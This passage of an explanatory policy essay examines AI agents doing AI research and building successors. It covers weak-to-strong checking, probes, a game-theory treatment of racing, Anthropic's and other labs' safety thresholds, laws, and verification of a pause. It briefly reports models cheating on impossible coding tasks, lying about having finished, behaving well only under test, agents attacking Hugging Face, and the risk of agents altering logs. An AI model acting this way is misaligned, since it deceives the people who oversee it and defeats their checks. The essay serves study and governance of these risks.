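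### The work that nobody can score

Bowkis and colleagues can accept all these results, because they are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Examples include deciding whether honesty tests on a weak model reveal anything about a stronger one, and combining many uncertain findings into a single estimate of how safe the next model is. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that benchmarks can measure, and agree that their results may not extend to this kind of work.

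Such work can go wrong even if the agents are not scheming. Training rewards them for research that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists long believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. But if an error leads to a powerful misaligned AI system, people might discover it only after deploying the system, when it could be too late.

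This argument doesn't measure how many errors would get through, but current models do make the kinds of error it describes. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied 29% of the time about having finished. People can still catch many of these errors easily.

Anthropic hopes that better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones will eventually help train agents for the harder judgments. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that to confirm an agent's skill has carried over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, someone would need a reliable way to judge the second kind. Breaking a hard judgment into easier parts might help, but current methods can't recombine the parts well when their errors are connected.

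Even if agents became very good at this work, Conitzer's objection to a complete handover would remain, because people would still have to align the system that takes over, with no later chance to correct it. He considers a possible solution where the system keeps consulting accurate simulations of people, but nobody can build those. A less accurate simulation would be something the AI had learned about people, and developers would already have had to get that right. The objection doesn't rule out experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, in which people choose the tests and can reject the results, and Conitzer favours getting some help from AI.

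### Looking inside a model

Since a model may behave well only during tests, researchers also examine its internal activity. One common tool is a probe, a simple detector that they train on examples of the activity they want to recognise. Vaid used one on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The probe scored agents on a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having permission to cheat. Agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without the label scored 0.35. This is only weak evidence that models treat acceptance as permission, because the margins of error overlap.

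Researchers can learn more by changing something inside the model and observing the effect. Nief and colleagues switched on their trained add-on only at the word "Qwen", the model's name in its standard opening message. This brought back most of the animal preference. When they switched it off there and left it on everywhere else, the preference largely disappeared. They could show where in the text the trait took effect, but they knew which trait to look for and had the original model for comparison.

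If a developer probes a successor and finds nothing, the model may be safe, or it may have a fault that the probe was not built to detect. Bowkis and colleagues regard probes, like honesty tests, as indirect evidence that someone still has to interpret. Probes can reveal information that is missing from a model's output, such as that it has recognised a test, but no probe can yet confirm that a model has the aims its developers intended.

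Developers could at least measure how good their checks are. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. The share found would roughly estimate c in the formula for twenty generations, but only for the kinds of error the first team thought to hide.

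## Whether developers and governments could slow it down

Slowing down would give developers time to find better ways of checking a successor's aims. Any one developer could slow down immediately, but the others might carry on. To slow down together, rivals would have to agree on what to stop and be able to verify that everyone had stopped. The leading companies have written rules about AI that speeds up AI research, but Anthropic's rarely require it to pause, and American state laws mostly require disclosure.

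### What kind of agreement would work

In Conitzer's game, a player who starts recursive self-improvement gains 1 but causes expected damage *r* to both players. The game also shows what an agreement to hold back would have to achieve. The table gives the result of each combination of choices, assuming the risks add up if both players start.

| Risks add up | Result | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 |
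|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2*r* each | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| One starts: result for the starter | 1 − *r* | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| One starts: result for the other | −*r* | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *r* is below 1/2, both players gain if both start, so they don't need an agreement. When *r* is between 1/2 and 1, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and need an agreement. When *r* is above 1, starting is foolish even for a player with no rival.

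In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold back is not enough, because each player gains 1 − *r* by breaking it. At *r* = 3/4 the gain is 1/4, so a fine slightly above 1/4 would remove the temptation if inspectors caught every breach. If they caught only half, the fine would have to be above 1/2. When *r* is above 1, the players need evidence of this more than an agreement, because a player who wrongly believes that *r* is 1/4 will start anyway, and both will suffer the damage.

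The results change in the version of the game where a second process adds no risk.

| A second process adds no risk | Result | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − *r* each | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| One starts: result for the starter | 1 − *r* | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| One starts: result for the other | −*r* | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 each | 0 | 0 |

At *r* = 3/4 the players no longer face a dilemma, since both gain if both start. When *r* is above 1, two outcomes are stable, because neither player wants to be the first to start or the first to stop.

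An agreement to hold back could then work without fines, as long as each player trusted the other to keep it. Suppose a player thinks the rival will start with probability *q*. Starting gives the player 1 − *r* whatever the rival does, while holding back gives −*qr* on average. Holding back is therefore better if *q* is below 1 − 1/*r*, which is one in three at *r* = 3/2 and nine in ten at *r* = 10. Players need less reassurance that the other will hold back when both believe the process is more dangerous.

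Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies in between. If a second process adds half as much risk as the first and *r* is 3/2, a player whose rival has started gets −5/4 by joining and −3/2 by holding back, so each player would still race if the other did. At *r* = 3, the player would do better to hold back.

If there are five developers instead of two and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 5*r* when all of them start. The dilemma then begins at *r* = 1/5 instead of 1/2, so a danger that two developers could sensibly accept might be too great for five.

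Conitzer suggests that developers could have ended up gradually in a race that leaves everyone worse off. They are used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious AI, so they expect everyone to do the same with self-improvement. In practice, developers also don't make a single decision to start self-improvement, but Conitzer points out that people could create a clear decision by defining a red line.

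### Anthropic's threshold

The companies' closest equivalent to such a line is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, includes one for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It would also cross it if its progress doubled, AI was plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seemed likely to bring further acceleration.

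Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise make in two. In the company's example, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. The baseline pace must be no slower than the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over three or more model generations before AI contributed much.

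Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it enough that the overall pace is steady or falling. Anthropic says that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that this has been hard to pin down.

In August, Anthropic said it had not crossed the threshold but was less confident than before, SiliconANGLE reported. After reading a private version of the same risk report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress,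 according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). A few days later, Cotra read METR's wider assessment and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

These views are closer than they sound. METR's main estimate was 1.9, and no present measurement can reliably distinguish that from 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, so the outcome depends heavily on the company's own forecast. Anthropic also decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

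### What crossing a threshold requires

If Anthropic crosses the threshold for automated research, it plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for trouble. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and publish the findings for outside review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, contrasts these plans with the company's rule on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic commits to keep protections at least as strong as specified ones if it crosses the weapons threshold, but for automated research it commits to pursue goals in a separate "roadmap", which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

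The duty to get an outside review is firmer. It applies whenever a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive the report with almost nothing removed. They can criticise the company publicly but must keep its secrets.

Anthropic's commitments to delay its work depend on its competitors.

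| Situation once a model crosses the threshold, or is about to | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until Anthropic's precautions are at least as good |
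| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak or unproven safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the others, though the policy does not state it. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover. In terms of Conitzer's game, the company promises to hold back when it is alone or when its rivals are careful, but not when a careless rival has started. That is a reasonable strategy if a second process adds little risk. But the first two rows apply only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about competitors' unreleased models, so it is also free to continue when it is uncertain.

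The promise that Anthropic dropped in February was simpler and applied regardless of what competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called it a "binary trigger". Under the current policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their case depends heavily on how dangerous competitors' models are, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

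OpenAI's rule was stricter on paper in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the "high" level for self-improvement, which requires stronger security, when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the "critical" level when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, and would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. However, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

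The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost. If a model reaches either, the framework calls for tighter security and a review of the case for safety before release or large-scale internal use. DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch estimates a chance of about 31% that DeepMind will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

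Crossing a safety threshold can lead a developer to interrupt its work. OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August after the model crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026* (2026). On 18 August, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the company announced a broader slowdown while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 17 Aug–21 Aug 2026* (2026). A developer can test fairly directly whether a model can break into computers, but it is much harder to establish whether AI has doubled the pace of research. OpenAI's response to a hacking threshold is therefore only weak evidence of how it would respond to one on self-improvement.

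### Red lines, proposals and laws

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on a red line against AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The red line also covers AI that creates new systems of similar or greater ability. It would still allow most of what frontier developers do now, since people approve each new model. It would restrain a later, more automated process only if those people could understand what they were approving.

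Anthropic loosened its policy on AI that can copy itself. Its first policy, from 2023, set a threshold for AI that could replicate and adapt by itself. In October 2024 the company turned this into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. It explained that it had set the original threshold before it understood the danger well, and that it now believed these abilities did not require the stricter standard. That may be right, but a threshold that a company can change as its models approach it gives outsiders little assurance.

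In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. His first concern, according to Brinsa, was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's first share filing, concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but considers the rest of its "Pacing the Frontier" plan useless unless the industry acts together.

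*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports a warning on 30 November by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI may soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Oversight and independent checks are most relevant to AI that builds its successors. The compact is still a proposal without agreed limits, and Britain would have to win over governments that see AI as a contest.

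The US Congress has one main AI safety bill before it, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates consider the draft weaker. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power might stop one dangerous model but would do little against a gradual process in which no single model looked much worse than the last. Proving the danger could also take longer than building the next model. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

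Several US states already have AI laws. California's requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

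These laws make developers' practices easier to see, but they do not limit how much AI research AI may do. They also do not necessarily turn Anthropic's voluntary thresholds into legal duties, because the company says it handles requirements such as California's in separate documents. The penalties are small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Anthropic took in nearly $17 billion between July and September, or about $1 million every eight minutes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a penalty deters a player only if it is larger than what the player gains by breaking the rule.

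### Checking that a rival has stopped

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each would also need to verify that the others had stopped and that none was secretly using the pause to get ahead.

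Verifying a pause is a higher standard than detecting a breach. Finding one hidden training run is enough to detect a breach, but to verify a pause, an inspector has to be confident that there are no hidden runs.

Cheating on a pause is much harder to detect for AI than for most weapons. A missile silo is a large structure with one purpose, whereas the chips used for a training run can also answer customers' questions or do scientific calculations. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not which program its chips are running. Developers also have a very strong incentive to cheat, because one that carried on while the others paused could take the lead.

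Looking for training runs that use enormous amounts of compute now seems a less promising way for inspectors to find frontier models. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and California's law uses that number to define a frontier model. An international limit set there would have missed most of Anthropic's releases that year. A lower limit would catch more of them, but inspectors would have many more training runs to examine.

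A ban on AI doing AI research would be even harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. Much of the research consists of small experiments and changes to code. Inspectors would need to know who had proposed and approved each one, and they could learn that only from a developer's internal records. Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI development would provide such records, but inspectors could rely on them only if they were sure that neither employees nor AI agents had altered them.

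Some outsiders already have part of this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI then made agreements with four organisations, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes. Both companies can still redact confidential information.

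Redaction is a serious problem for verification. Anthropic justified the redactions in METR's October assessment by saying the details could help other developers. The evidence most likely to convince a rival may therefore also be the most useful to it. One solution is an inspector who sees everything but reports only whether the developer is keeping the agreement. Rivals would have to trust the inspector's judgment, and governments would probably have to protect the inspector's independence.

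Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a sign that verification is possible. It adds that such arrangements took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long. But incomplete verification might be enough. If a second process adds no risk and both sides believe that *r* is 10, each will hold back even if it thinks the other is more likely than not to cheat. Shared evidence of the danger could therefore make up for some weakness in the inspections, unless one side privately thought the danger was small.

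### Whether a pause would make things worse

A pause could leave everyone less safe if only careful developers observed it. According to Anthropic's policy, developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. An agreed pause could have the same effect if some developers secretly cheated. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

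This is a good argument against stopping alone for long, but not against a joint pause that developers can verify. It also assumes that a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. A developer with a clear lead can use some of it to work on safety without falling behind, and Anthropic acknowledges this in its commitments for that case.

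If the chief executives are sincere, each would hold back if the others did. Their companies would then be in the version of the game with two stable outcomes, and governments could help them move to the better one by organising the talks and the inspections. But a company gives up little by making such statements, and its other commitments may give it reasons not to hold back. In Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve it. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Pausing the development of new models could make it much harder for the company to earn the money to pay for these.

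A government could impose the same delay on every developer in its country, so that none would lose ground to a domestic competitor. Foreign developers could still catch up, and because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, the pressure to end a national pause might become intense within months. Developers could still use that time to make the security improvements that Christiano wants them to make first. MIRI thinks aligning a superintelligence might take several generations, and only an international agreement could sustain a pause for anywhere near that long.
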